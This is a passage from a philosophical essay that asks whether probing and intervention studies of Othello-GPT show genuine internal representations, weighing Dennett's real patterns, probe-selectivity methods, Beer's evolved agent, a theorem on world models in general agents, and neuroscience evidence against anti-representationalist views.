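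Hutto and Myin also have to explain how people come to have content. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, accuses them of a double standard. He argues that if they judged language by the standard they apply to basic minds, they would have to accept representations in both or deny meaning everywhere. Hutto and Myin answer that an account of language can draw on more than covariation and biological function, including findings from anthropology and developmental psychology. That answer is fair in principle, because different resources may explain different things, but their account is still a sketch. Heras-Escribano (2025), who is sympathetic to radical embodied approaches, objects in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content* that they assume the step from directedness to content without explaining it. Korbak made a similar complaint.

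An enactivist can therefore consistently accept all the findings about Othello-GPT, but doing so concedes a great deal. Hutto and Myin say that correspondences between inner states and the environment explain why the success of basic cognition is no accident. On this view, Othello-GPT plays legally because its inner states match the board. Radical enactivists who accept this can't say that Othello-GPT has no central model, as Brooks said of his robots, or that none of its states stands in for anything, as van Gelder said of the governor. They can still deny that a mismatch with the board makes a state false.

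## Is the world model in the network or in our description of it?

The dispute about content assumes that Othello-GPT has a board state, but one can question that too. Experimenters find the board state by fitting a probe to labels that the network never receives. Kolen thought that an observer's choices determine which states a recurrent network appears to have. If the same is true of probes, the board state may be in our description of the network rather than in the network.

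### Dennett's compression test

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real or just a useful way of talking about behaviour. He started with a simpler case, six printed frames of 900 dots each. A program had printed five black bars in each frame by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and had added random noise, more in some frames than in others.

Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, giving the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". In the noisiest frame, listing the exceptions would take as many bits as listing the dots, so the bar pattern is not real by this test.

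Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes the test as a comparison of description lengths:

$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$

Here $L(D)$ is the number of bits needed to list the data outright, $L(H)$ the number needed to state a hypothesis about the pattern, and $L(D \mid H)$ the number needed to fill in the remaining details. The bits needed to state the hypothesis are easy to forget. Naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter compresses the data less than it seems to, because a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long.

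For a decoded board, the hypothesis is the probe. Its 98,304 weights take up about 3.1 million bits at 32 bits each. Suppose the data are the boards from a large number of games, and the receiver already has the network's activations. Without the probe, a code based on how often squares are empty, "mine" or "yours" needs about 94 bits per board. A probe that gets 99.6 per cent of squares right reduces that to about 3 bits. The total saving exceeds the size of the weights after roughly 35,000 boards, or fewer than 600 games.

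The decoded board therefore passes easily, but so would the output of a probe that could only tell empty squares from occupied ones. A receiver who had the list of moves could also reconstruct every board exactly with a short program for the rules of Othello, without using the activations. So far the test shows only that boards are a real pattern in games of Othello, which is not in dispute.

### How much of the board does the probe supply?

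The moves determine the board, so an activation can't contain more information about the board than the moves do. Training can only make that information easier to read. But a flexible enough probe might work out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raise this worry about probes in general, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises it about the first successful Othello probes, which had two layers of weights.

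An untrained network can help test whether a probe works out the board itself or reads it from the network. Li and colleagues' two-layer probes did badly on an untrained network at every depth, with error rising from 25.5 per cent after the first layer to 26.4 per cent after the last. This is evidence that the probes don't work out the board themselves, unless the random weights had scrambled the moves too much for them to use.

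Switching the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours" provides a better check of whether the network or the probe computes the board. Linear probes read the board almost perfectly with "mine" and "yours" but not with black and white, although the two sets of labels differ only by whose turn it is. A probe that can't combine a disc's label with whose turn it is can hardly be computing which discs have flipped over twenty moves, so the network must have computed that.

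The maps in language models need a similar check, because a place's name can reveal its location. Garg predicted coordinates using only the short strings of letters in each name, and got an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places worldwide, well below the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark's probes reached. For New York City, Garg's method got 0.33, while the probes got 0.22 on the smaller Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the largest. The New York scores are therefore not evidence of a street-level map.

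### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's own check measures how much a probe can memorize. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They also created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe has to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity.

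| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its score on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind scored slightly higher on random answers (93.0 per cent) than on real ones (92.3).

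*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. The method that was most selective in the paper's other experiments still got 74 per cent of random tags right. One reason this can happen is that ELMo's activations carry information about which word is present, which helps with any task that depends on the word.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applied the idea to networks that track a changing state, which is closer to Othello. The tasks included tracking nested brackets and whether a running count was odd or even. On both, probes were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Probes fitted to labels shuffled between sequences were right about 24 per cent of the time for brackets and 50 per cent for the count, no better than guessing from position in the sequence alone.

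Testing a probe on shuffled labels can show whether it memorizes, but not whether it calculates the board from the moves. A shuffled Othello board doesn't follow from the moves, so even a probe that applied the rules perfectly would fail to predict it. Comparing the two sets of disc labels is more useful for addressing the worry about Othello.

### The price of a probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, brought probing close to Dennett's test by measuring cost as well as accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and she can use a probe to do it, but then Bob needs the probe too. The total length is

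$L = L(\text{probe}) - \sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$,

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label $y_i$ after reading the activation $x_i$. Every confident mistake adds many bits, and so does every weight that has to be specified precisely.

Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags. In the first layer that takes context into account, the probe's accuracy was 97.5 per cent for real tags and 91.9 for random ones, but the real tags took only 85 kilobits to send and the random ones took 470. In the layer below, which encodes each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), yet they still took more kilobits to send (267 against 163). The method also removes units that a probe doesn't need. In the first contextual layer, it reduced a probe's two hidden layers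 from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another set of part-of-speech tests, accuracy was 97.8 per cent on the trained ELMo and 95.7 per cent on a version with random weights above the lowest layer. The code lengths were 209 and 273 kilobits respectively.

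In another version of the method, Alice doesn't send the probe. She sends the labels in batches, and after each batch she and Bob fit the same probe to all the labels sent so far and use it to code the next batch. The total code is short if the probe learns from few labels. This version also gave the real tags a shorter code than the random ones, at 96 and 515 kilobits for the first contextual layer.

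Li et al. and Nanda et al. reported accuracies for Othello, not code lengths. But a linear probe that needs only about 100,000 samples to read the board almost perfectly would probably do well by either method.

### From the game to the network

We have to apply Dennett's test to Othello-GPT's own behaviour to find out whether the board is a pattern in the network and not just in the game. Dennett's favourite example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, an enormous arrangement of these cells could work as a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognized that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, without having to follow trillions of cells as an observer who knew only the rule would.

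We can shorten the description of Othello-GPT in a similar way. Its full description contains about 25 million weights, but "it predicts legal moves" is nearly always enough to tell us what kind of move it will favour. The short description doesn't require an inner board, though, and would fit a gigantic table of memorized positions just as well.

That is a general problem with patterns in behaviour. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. When asked for seven times two, Hans tapped fourteen times, but he was responding to unintentional cues from the people around him. Grzankowski concludes that to judge whether a system is intelligent, researchers have to study how it produces its answers.

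Interventions provide the missing data. In an ordinary run, the decoded board almost always matches the real one, so the probe's weights save almost nothing. Editing one square makes the two boards differ, which changes the predictions based on them. The last column of the table gives rough averages per position, based on Nanda and colleagues' edits.

| Description of the network | What it has to state | Errors about legal moves after an edit |
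|---|---|---|
| The full computation | 25 million weights | None |
| It favours legal moves on the real board | The rules | About 2.7 |
| It favours legal moves on the decoded board | The rules and 98,304 probe weights | About 0.1 |

Only the last description is both fairly short and accurate for edited runs. Freeborn stresses that probes are the investigator's tools and that the network works without them. But the network's later layers also use the codes, since they respond when the codes are edited. The experimenter chooses the label "mine" and which directions to look for, but does not determine how those layers respond, especially not on boards that no legal game can produce.

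### Mild realism

Dennett places his own view, which he calls mild realism, between two others. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Richard Rorty, as Dennett reads him, thought the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett replies that people could get rich by betting on the predictions of everyday psychology, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on those of astrology.

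By this standard the decoded board is real, since anyone who bet on it after an edit would win. Dennett also expects real patterns to have effects that experimenters can test by changing one thing at a time. For example, a sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does. Successful interventions therefore fit mild realism and count heavily against Rorty's position. They even give some support to Fodor's position, because the codes are separate states inside the system, though nothing suggests that the codes form sentences in an inner language, as Fodor thought beliefs do.

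Mild realism also allows two conflicting patterns to be equally real. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both make money betting on their predictions, and no further fact determines which of them has found the true pattern. The choice between describing Othello-GPT as a board plus the rules and as a collection of rough local rules looks similar. The board description is simpler, but the local rules explain some of the mistakes. A tidy pattern can also come from an untidy process. Dennett made bars like those in his frames by starting with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly recolouring each small group to match its majority.

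The two ways of labelling discs are a different case, more like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett takes this analogy from Donald Davidson, who used it for rival interpretations of a person. The labels "black" and "mine" never lead to conflicting predictions once one knows whose turn it is, so having both is no reason to doubt that the board is real.

There might still have been a second, independent code for the same squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for one after the fifth layer, where a linear probe was 99.4 per cent accurate. The paper removed the directions the probe used for a square, fitted a new probe to what remained, and found that accuracy fell to 33 per cent, which it calls chance. The figure is odd, because always answering "empty" should do better unless the three answers were weighted equally. If it is right, there is no second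 linear code, though there could still be a nonlinear one.

### Ease of interpretation

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a stricter criterion in 2021. Two programs can produce the same outputs using different algorithms, and you can't tell which one is running from a short description of the outputs. Millhouse therefore looks at how hard it is to faithfully interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to translate the system's physical states into the states the pattern describes.

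For Othello-GPT, the probe is that program. A linear probe for one square has 1,536 weights, while a two-layer probe with 100 hidden units has 51,500. Switching the labels to "mine" and "yours" made the linear probe work, so Millhouse's criterion gives a reason beyond convenience to prefer those labels.

However, the criterion can't be the program's length alone. A short program can turn a written list of moves into a board, and nobody thinks the list contains a board in any interesting sense. The word "faithfully" may rule this out, since the list doesn't do anything with the board. Otherwise the criterion would also have to limit how much computation the program does, and a linear probe does very little.

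Dennett's own test may also be too generous. McAllister (2026) takes up the question in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, which appears in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, a volume Millhouse co-edited.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan separates a computational theory of a system from an account of what the system's states are about, a distinction Dennett's test doesn't make. On her view, the theory specifies the mathematical function the system computes and the states and steps by which it computes it. Talk of what those states are about is a gloss that connects the mathematics to whatever the researchers want to explain. The gloss can be useful, even indispensable in practice, but it isn't part of the theory.

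In Othello-GPT, the theory would describe how earlier layers produce certain vectors and how later layers turn them into sixty scores. The gloss would be "E6 holds one of my discs." Someone could invent a puzzle about seating dinner guests with exactly the same structure as Othello. The same network would solve it without any change in its weights, and researchers would then gloss the vector for E6 as a fact about a guest.

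Interventions support realism about what Egan puts in the theory by showing that the vectors exist and systematically affect the output. They can't show that representational content is more than a gloss, because an experimenter edits numbers, and the mathematical description already covers every effect of the edit. The main alternative is a teleological theory such as Millikan's, on which the history of training fixes what the codes are about. But that history would have to favour discs over dinner guests, and a training set of only tokens may not do so.

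### Representation without meaningful parts

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that deep networks represent their targets in the way that scientific models do, but only as highly idealized models. Physicists, for example, have simulated flowing liquids with particles that hop around a grid in discrete steps. The model captures the overall flow, but the liquid contains no such grid. Duede argues that a network's inputs and outputs similarly stand for features of the world, but that there is no good reason to think its units, layers or weights do.

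One of his arguments concerns distributed networks, in which every unit helps to represent everything. In the extreme case, he says, only the entire function can represent any particular thing, and retraining could change what every unit contributes. He uses this argument against people who find detailed meanings inside networks, but he grants that internal states can be representations in another sense, as mechanisms with identifiable effects on behaviour.

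Duede's argument works well for the individual units of Othello-GPT but less well for directions in its activations. Editing the direction for the square d5 changes only the moves that depend on that square, so some parts of the network's state do have a specific interpretation. But Duede calls a model "fine-grained" only if most of its parts have one. A three-way probe depends on only two directions per square, so the board takes up at most 128 of the 512 dimensions. Researchers have interpreted some of the rest, such as the signal for flipped discs, but Othello-GPT is still some way from being fine-grained.

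### Does instrumentalism help the anti-representationalist?

An instrumentalist treats a theory's terms as tools for prediction that need not refer to anything. An instrumentalist about decoded boards would treat "the network represents a white disc on E6" as only a useful way to predict moves. Dennett declined to say whether his own view was instrumentalist or realist. Egan's view is instrumentalist about content but not about the states that carry it.

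Hutto and Myin might welcome this reading, because it doesn't treat content as a further fact about the network. But they also hold that people with a language really have contentful thoughts, and Dennett treats belief in people the same way he treats it in a chess computer. If content is only ever a useful description, then their distinction between basic and linguistic minds is only about how useful that description is.

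Chemero has less reason to welcome it. His claim is about which tools scientists should use, which is the only question for an instrumentalist. If describing an edited network's inner board is the simplest accurate way to predict what the network will do, then by that standard scientists are justified in describing it. Chemero could fairly reply that the codes are just variables in a dynamical model, but the description is simple because it matches those variables to squares, and the rules of Othello apply to squares. Without that match, the model would need another way to state what 1,036 different arrangements of discs do.

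Whether to call this match "representation" is a further question. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference talk, considers three options: existing theories of representation might apply to networks without changes, they might apply with changes, or networks might need their own theory. The talk finds the first unlikely, partly because most networks learn from texts and photos that people made, and warns that the third could lead researchers to give up explaining networks with the methods of cognitive science. If networks do need their own theory, board codes could be excellent tools for prediction without being representations in the sense that anti-representationalists reject.

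Instrumentalism therefore changes what the two sides have to show without settling the dispute, and the answer can differ from one system to another. A short equation predicts everything the arms of Watt's governor do, and adding that their angle represents the engine's speed doesn't shorten the description. By Dennett's test, van Gelder was right to describe the governor without representations. Othello-GPT has no such equation, so predicting its moves without describing its board would mean working through 25 million weights.

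## Do representations in artificial networks tell us anything about organisms?

Anti-representationalists make claims about frogs, babies and people, not about programs that predict Othello moves. Suppose that Othello-GPT's board state is a representation in every sense that matters. One could still draw three quite different conclusions about organisms from it:

- Representations can arise in a system that learns only by prediction.
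- Some tasks are impossible without representations.
- Animals have representations.

One network is enough to show that prediction can produce representations. That would count against Hutto and Myin's charge that a predicting brain has no source for its contents. It wouldn't count against Brooks, van Gelder or Chemero, who never said that inner models were impossible. Brooks, for example, was arguing against building robots that had them.

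Proof that some tasks are impossible without representations would count more heavily against anti-representationalism. It would refute Brooks if the tasks included those he wanted his robots to do, and it would end Chemero's hope of explaining even representation-hungry tasks without representations. But finding representations in any number of networks could not prove that the tasks require them, and a single system that did the tasks without representations would show that they don't.

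If animals have representations, then the claim that cognition involves none is false. If those representations are needed to explain what animals do, then Chemero's claim about explanation is doubtful too. Establishing either point requires evidence about animals. A network can make either more plausible, but only to the extent that the network and the animal face similar problems and solve them by similar means.

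### Beer's evolved agent

Artificial networks also provide existence proofs for anti-representationalism. Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses a simulated agent that tells circles from diamonds without any inner state that obviously stands for the difference.

The agent is a disc that can move left and right while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven rays fan out from it over an angle of 30 degrees, and each ray that hits an object excites a sensory neuron, more strongly the closer the object is. The sensory neurons feed five interconnected interneurons, and these drive two motor neurons that push in opposite directions. The state $s_i$ of each neuron changes according to

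$\tau_i \dfrac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i$

Here $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron's state changes, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $j$, $g_j$ and $\theta_j$ adjust that neuron's sensitivity, $\sigma$ keeps its output between 0 and 1, and $I_i$ is any input from a ray. Because each state takes time to fade, the agent responds to what it has recently sensed as well as what it senses now.

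A genetic algorithm repeatedly varied the agents' weights and other parameters, favouring agents that ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials used for selection and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones. It moves underneath the object, then sweeps back and forth. The sweeps shrink until the agent is centred if the object is a circle, but it moves far away if the object is a diamond. Tests with other shapes showed that it relies mainly on width. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond about 42, and the agent switches from catching to avoiding at about 33.

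To find out when the agent decides, Beer turned circles into diamonds at later and later points in their fall and recorded whether the agent still made a catch. As the switch came later, the outcome flipped several times. It would have flipped only once if the agent decided at a single moment. The agent seemed largely committed to a catch during its first sweep, uncommitted during later ones, and committed again each time it reversed direction. The outcome became fixed only when the catch was nearly complete.

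Beer found no detectors for circles or corners, and no sign that any combination of interneurons stood for width. When an object hung still at close range, the agent reversed its normal behaviour, moving under diamonds and away from circles. Its ability to tell the shapes apart therefore depends on its own movement and the object's fall as well as on its neurons. Beer explained the behaviour by tracing how neural activity and position change together. From this analysis, Beer correctly predicted that briefly disabling one connection at a crucial moment would make the agent avoid circles. An explanation without representations can thus predict the specific effect of an intervention, as the board description did for Othello-GPT.

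The agent shows much less about tasks that involve absent things. Beer concedes that the object is always in view, so the task may not be representation-hungry enough to test the idea. A probe might also be able to read width from the interneurons at some moments, since width affects what they do. Beer would not call that representation. He warns that if "representation" comes to mean only a correlated internal state, computational theories of mind lose their empirical force. Bechtel and van Gelder disagreed about Watt's governor for much the same reason.

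Marstaller, Hintze and Adami drew the opposite conclusion from similar experiments in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012). They evolved two types of network to solve a categorization task, and measured representation as the information that internal states carry about the environment beyond what the sensors currently supply. They argue that we should expect adaptation to produce representation. Their measure is better than simple correlation because it picks out what the agent has retained, but it is still a quantity of information, which Hutto and Myin would count as covariation.

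### What a transcript leaves out

Othello-GPT has no body and no surroundings to sense, so its internal representation of the board is weak evidence about animals that can look at the things they are acting on. It is more relevant to animals that have to act on something they can no longer sense.

The input also comes in human notation. People have already divided the game into moves, given each square its own token and left out irrelevant details such as the lighting or the players' hands. An animal receives continuous signals from its senses, and sorting them into objects is a large part of its problem. Beer chose his task because he considers this sorting one of the most fundamental things an agent has to do. Words give language models even more help, because they already divide the world in ways that people find useful.

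The network's predictions don't affect the transcript either. If Othello-GPT predicts the wrong move in training, its weights change but the game continues as before. When Beer's agent moves, its sensor readings change immediately, and it needs those changes to tell the shapes apart.

The training signal is also unusual. After every move of every training game, the training algorithm works out how to adjust each of the network's weights. Animals rarely get the right answer so often, and they start with nervous systems that evolution has already shaped. But some animals learn from prediction errors. Certain fish produce electrical pulses and sense how nearby objects distort the resulting field. *Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini 2018) describes experiments that added an artificial distortion after every pulse. Within minutes, the fish's sensory system learned to cancel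 it out. Unlike Othello-GPT, which predicts moves in games it doesn't affect, the fish is predicting the effects of its own actions.

These differences do not undermine the claim that prediction can produce representations, because a system need not resemble an animal to show that this is possible. But they do make it risky to infer that animals solve problems the way Othello-GPT does. A general proof that certain abilities require a model would avoid this problem, since it would apply to any system with those abilities.

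### A proof about flexible agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a proof of this kind in *General agents contain world models*, partly as an answer to Brooks. They use "world model" in the stronger, predictive sense of an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent is a fixed rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must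 be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\dfrac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$

Suppose $P$ is one half and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as the best possible one. If the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate of $P$ is off by at most about 0.075. With 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.0075.

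The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing what it does first. Suppose a lever turns on a light with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for the light to come on at most 50 times in 100 presses, or more than 50 times, and its first action must show which goal it has chosen. A competent agent will choose the more likely one. An experimenter can then repeat the test with thresholds other than 50. If the agent's choice switches at around 70, the light probably comes on about 70 per cent of the time.

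Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of the environment, and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

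The theorem doesn't apply to Othello-GPT, which has no goals and predicts one move at a time. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. A frog that snaps at any small dark thing that passes may be closer to such an agent than to the maintenance robot. Human adults are the clearest natural example of agents that can reach varied, distant goals, and Hutto and Myin already accept that people with language have contentful thoughts.

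A more basic reply is that a model an experimenter can recover from an agent's behaviour need not be stored inside the agent. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The policy is what the agent would do given any history and any goal. A giant table listing the right action for each case would have the same policy, and their method would recover the same probabilities from it, although the table contains no probabilities. Brooks could therefore accept that a capable robot's behaviour reflects how the world works and still deny that the robot has a central model.

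Real agents have limited memory, so an agent with very many goals would need a more compact way to store what it knows. A compact record of what each action leads to would be a model by anyone's definition. But I don't find this argument in the theorem, and its proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of goals.

The theorem does remove one reason to do without models, which is that they are hard to learn. An agent this flexible has had to learn the equivalent of a model anyway.

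People sometimes cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. That would make Watt's governor a model of its engine. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would also meet that condition.

### Representations in brains

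Thomson and Piccinini think neuroscientists have already shown that animals have representations, because they routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. Thomson and Piccinini count a neural signal as a sensory representation if it carries information about something outside the system, belongs to a range of signals that maps systematically onto a range of external states, and guides behaviour. The signal's content comes from the function of the system that produces it.

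One of their examples is a region of the monkey brain called MT, where recordings show that most neurons respond best to movement in a particular direction. When experimenters stimulated a spot whose neurons preferred one direction, the monkeys tended to respond as if they had seen movement in that direction. When experimenters inactivated the region with chemicals, the monkeys became much worse at judging motion but not at other visual tasks. Recording from these neurons is like probing an artificial network, and stimulating them is like editing the network's internal state.

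Another example involves a cue that is no longer visible. A monkey stares at a central point while the cue flashes elsewhere on the screen. After a delay, the monkey has to look at the place where the cue was. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex stay active during the delay, and which ones do so depends on where the cue appeared. This activity might just be preparation for the eye movement, so experimenters sometimes required the monkey to look the opposite way. In that version, the activity of 59 per cent of the neurons depended on the cue's location, and that of 25 per cent depended on the direction of the movement. Monkeys with damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex were worse at looking towards remembered places on the opposite side, but they could still look there if the cue stayed visible.

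Beer points out that any system with slowly changing internal states can respond to things that are no longer there, and that few people would call every such state a representation. But the monkey's neurons preserve the particular location it needs, as well as keeping it from reacting immediately. This is better evidence for representations in animals than anything found in Othello-GPT, though Hutto and Myin could still describe it as a lasting change that is specific to one location but has no content.

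Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, objects to saying that scientists "observe" representations. A scientist may be able to observe a neuron's electrical activity with an electrode, but needs a theory of what representations are to decide that the activity is one. Drayson concludes that the experiments are at best evidence for theories that posit representations. That is right, but it doesn't weaken the evidence.

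Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* (2023) makes a more damaging case. He applies the four conditions for structural representation that he had earlier applied to thermostats and smoke alarms, and argues that no known neural state meets them. A single neuron's response has no obvious parts that could correspond to parts of its target. The brain contains many map-like regions, such as the strip of cortex where neighbouring neurons mostly respond to touch on neighbouring parts of the body. But Facchin argues that this layout doesn't guide behaviour, because the animal would act the same if its neurons were moved around but kept all their connections.

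Both sides cite an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues (2016), who gave rats infrared sensors connected to the touch region of the brain. Facchin stresses that all the rats learned to use the sensors well, though more slowly when the connections didn't follow the layout of the body. Thomson and Piccinini stress that scrambling the connections after a rat has learned to use them leaves it disoriented. These findings are compatible, because a rat that has learned what each signal indicates will make mistakes if the signals change, but it could have learned to use a different arrangement as well. The rat's brain evidently uses the signals, but may not use their spatial arrangement. The evidence on Othello-GPT is similar, since its later layers depend on the code for each square but perhaps not on how the codes are arranged.

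Facchin also objects that neurons rarely correspond to one thing each. Neurons in MT respond to an object's position, size, speed and depth as well as its direction of motion. Many philosophers consider the neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire at particular places the best example of an inner map, but these neurons also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. Such mixed responses would be a serious problem if each neuron had to be a separate part of the map. But in Othello-GPT, the code for a square is a direction across many units, and any one unit can contribute to many codes. Something similar could be true of brains.

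Facchin also considers patterns across many neurons. He grants that all the responses a brain region can produce may, taken together, share the structure of a set of stimuli. But he objects that the region produces those responses at different times, so they can't be parts of a single map at one moment. This objection doesn't apply to Othello-GPT, where one activation contains the codes for all 64 squares. To answer Facchin, neuroscientists would need to find several such codes present together in a brain and show that the animal relies on the relations among them.

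### Comparing activity in networks and brains

Researchers can also compare a network with a brain directly. They show both the same pictures, measure the distances between each system's responses to different pictures, and correlate the two sets of distances, as Laakso and Cottrell did with pairs of networks. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis.

If a close match appeared only after training, and networks trained on other tasks matched the brain less well, it would suggest that the network's task has something in common with what the brain does. It could also help neuroscientists decide which distinctions to look for. But a match can also come from similarities among the pictures, and, as with two networks, it doesn't guarantee a similar mechanism. Facchin adds that brain responses can resemble each other because of what a person is doing. A smiling face and a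 puppy might produce similar activity because the person judges both to be pleasant, even if the brain represents them differently.

The comparison, like a probe, can't show that either system uses the distinctions it reveals, let alone that the system's states have content. Matching interventions would be more convincing. Experimenters could stimulate neurons in MT that prefer leftward motion, make the corresponding edit in a network trained to judge motion, and check whether the monkey and the network then make the same mistakes. If they did, the network might help explain how the monkey's brain acquires such a code and uses it, although the evidence that the monkey uses the code would still come from experiments on the monkey.
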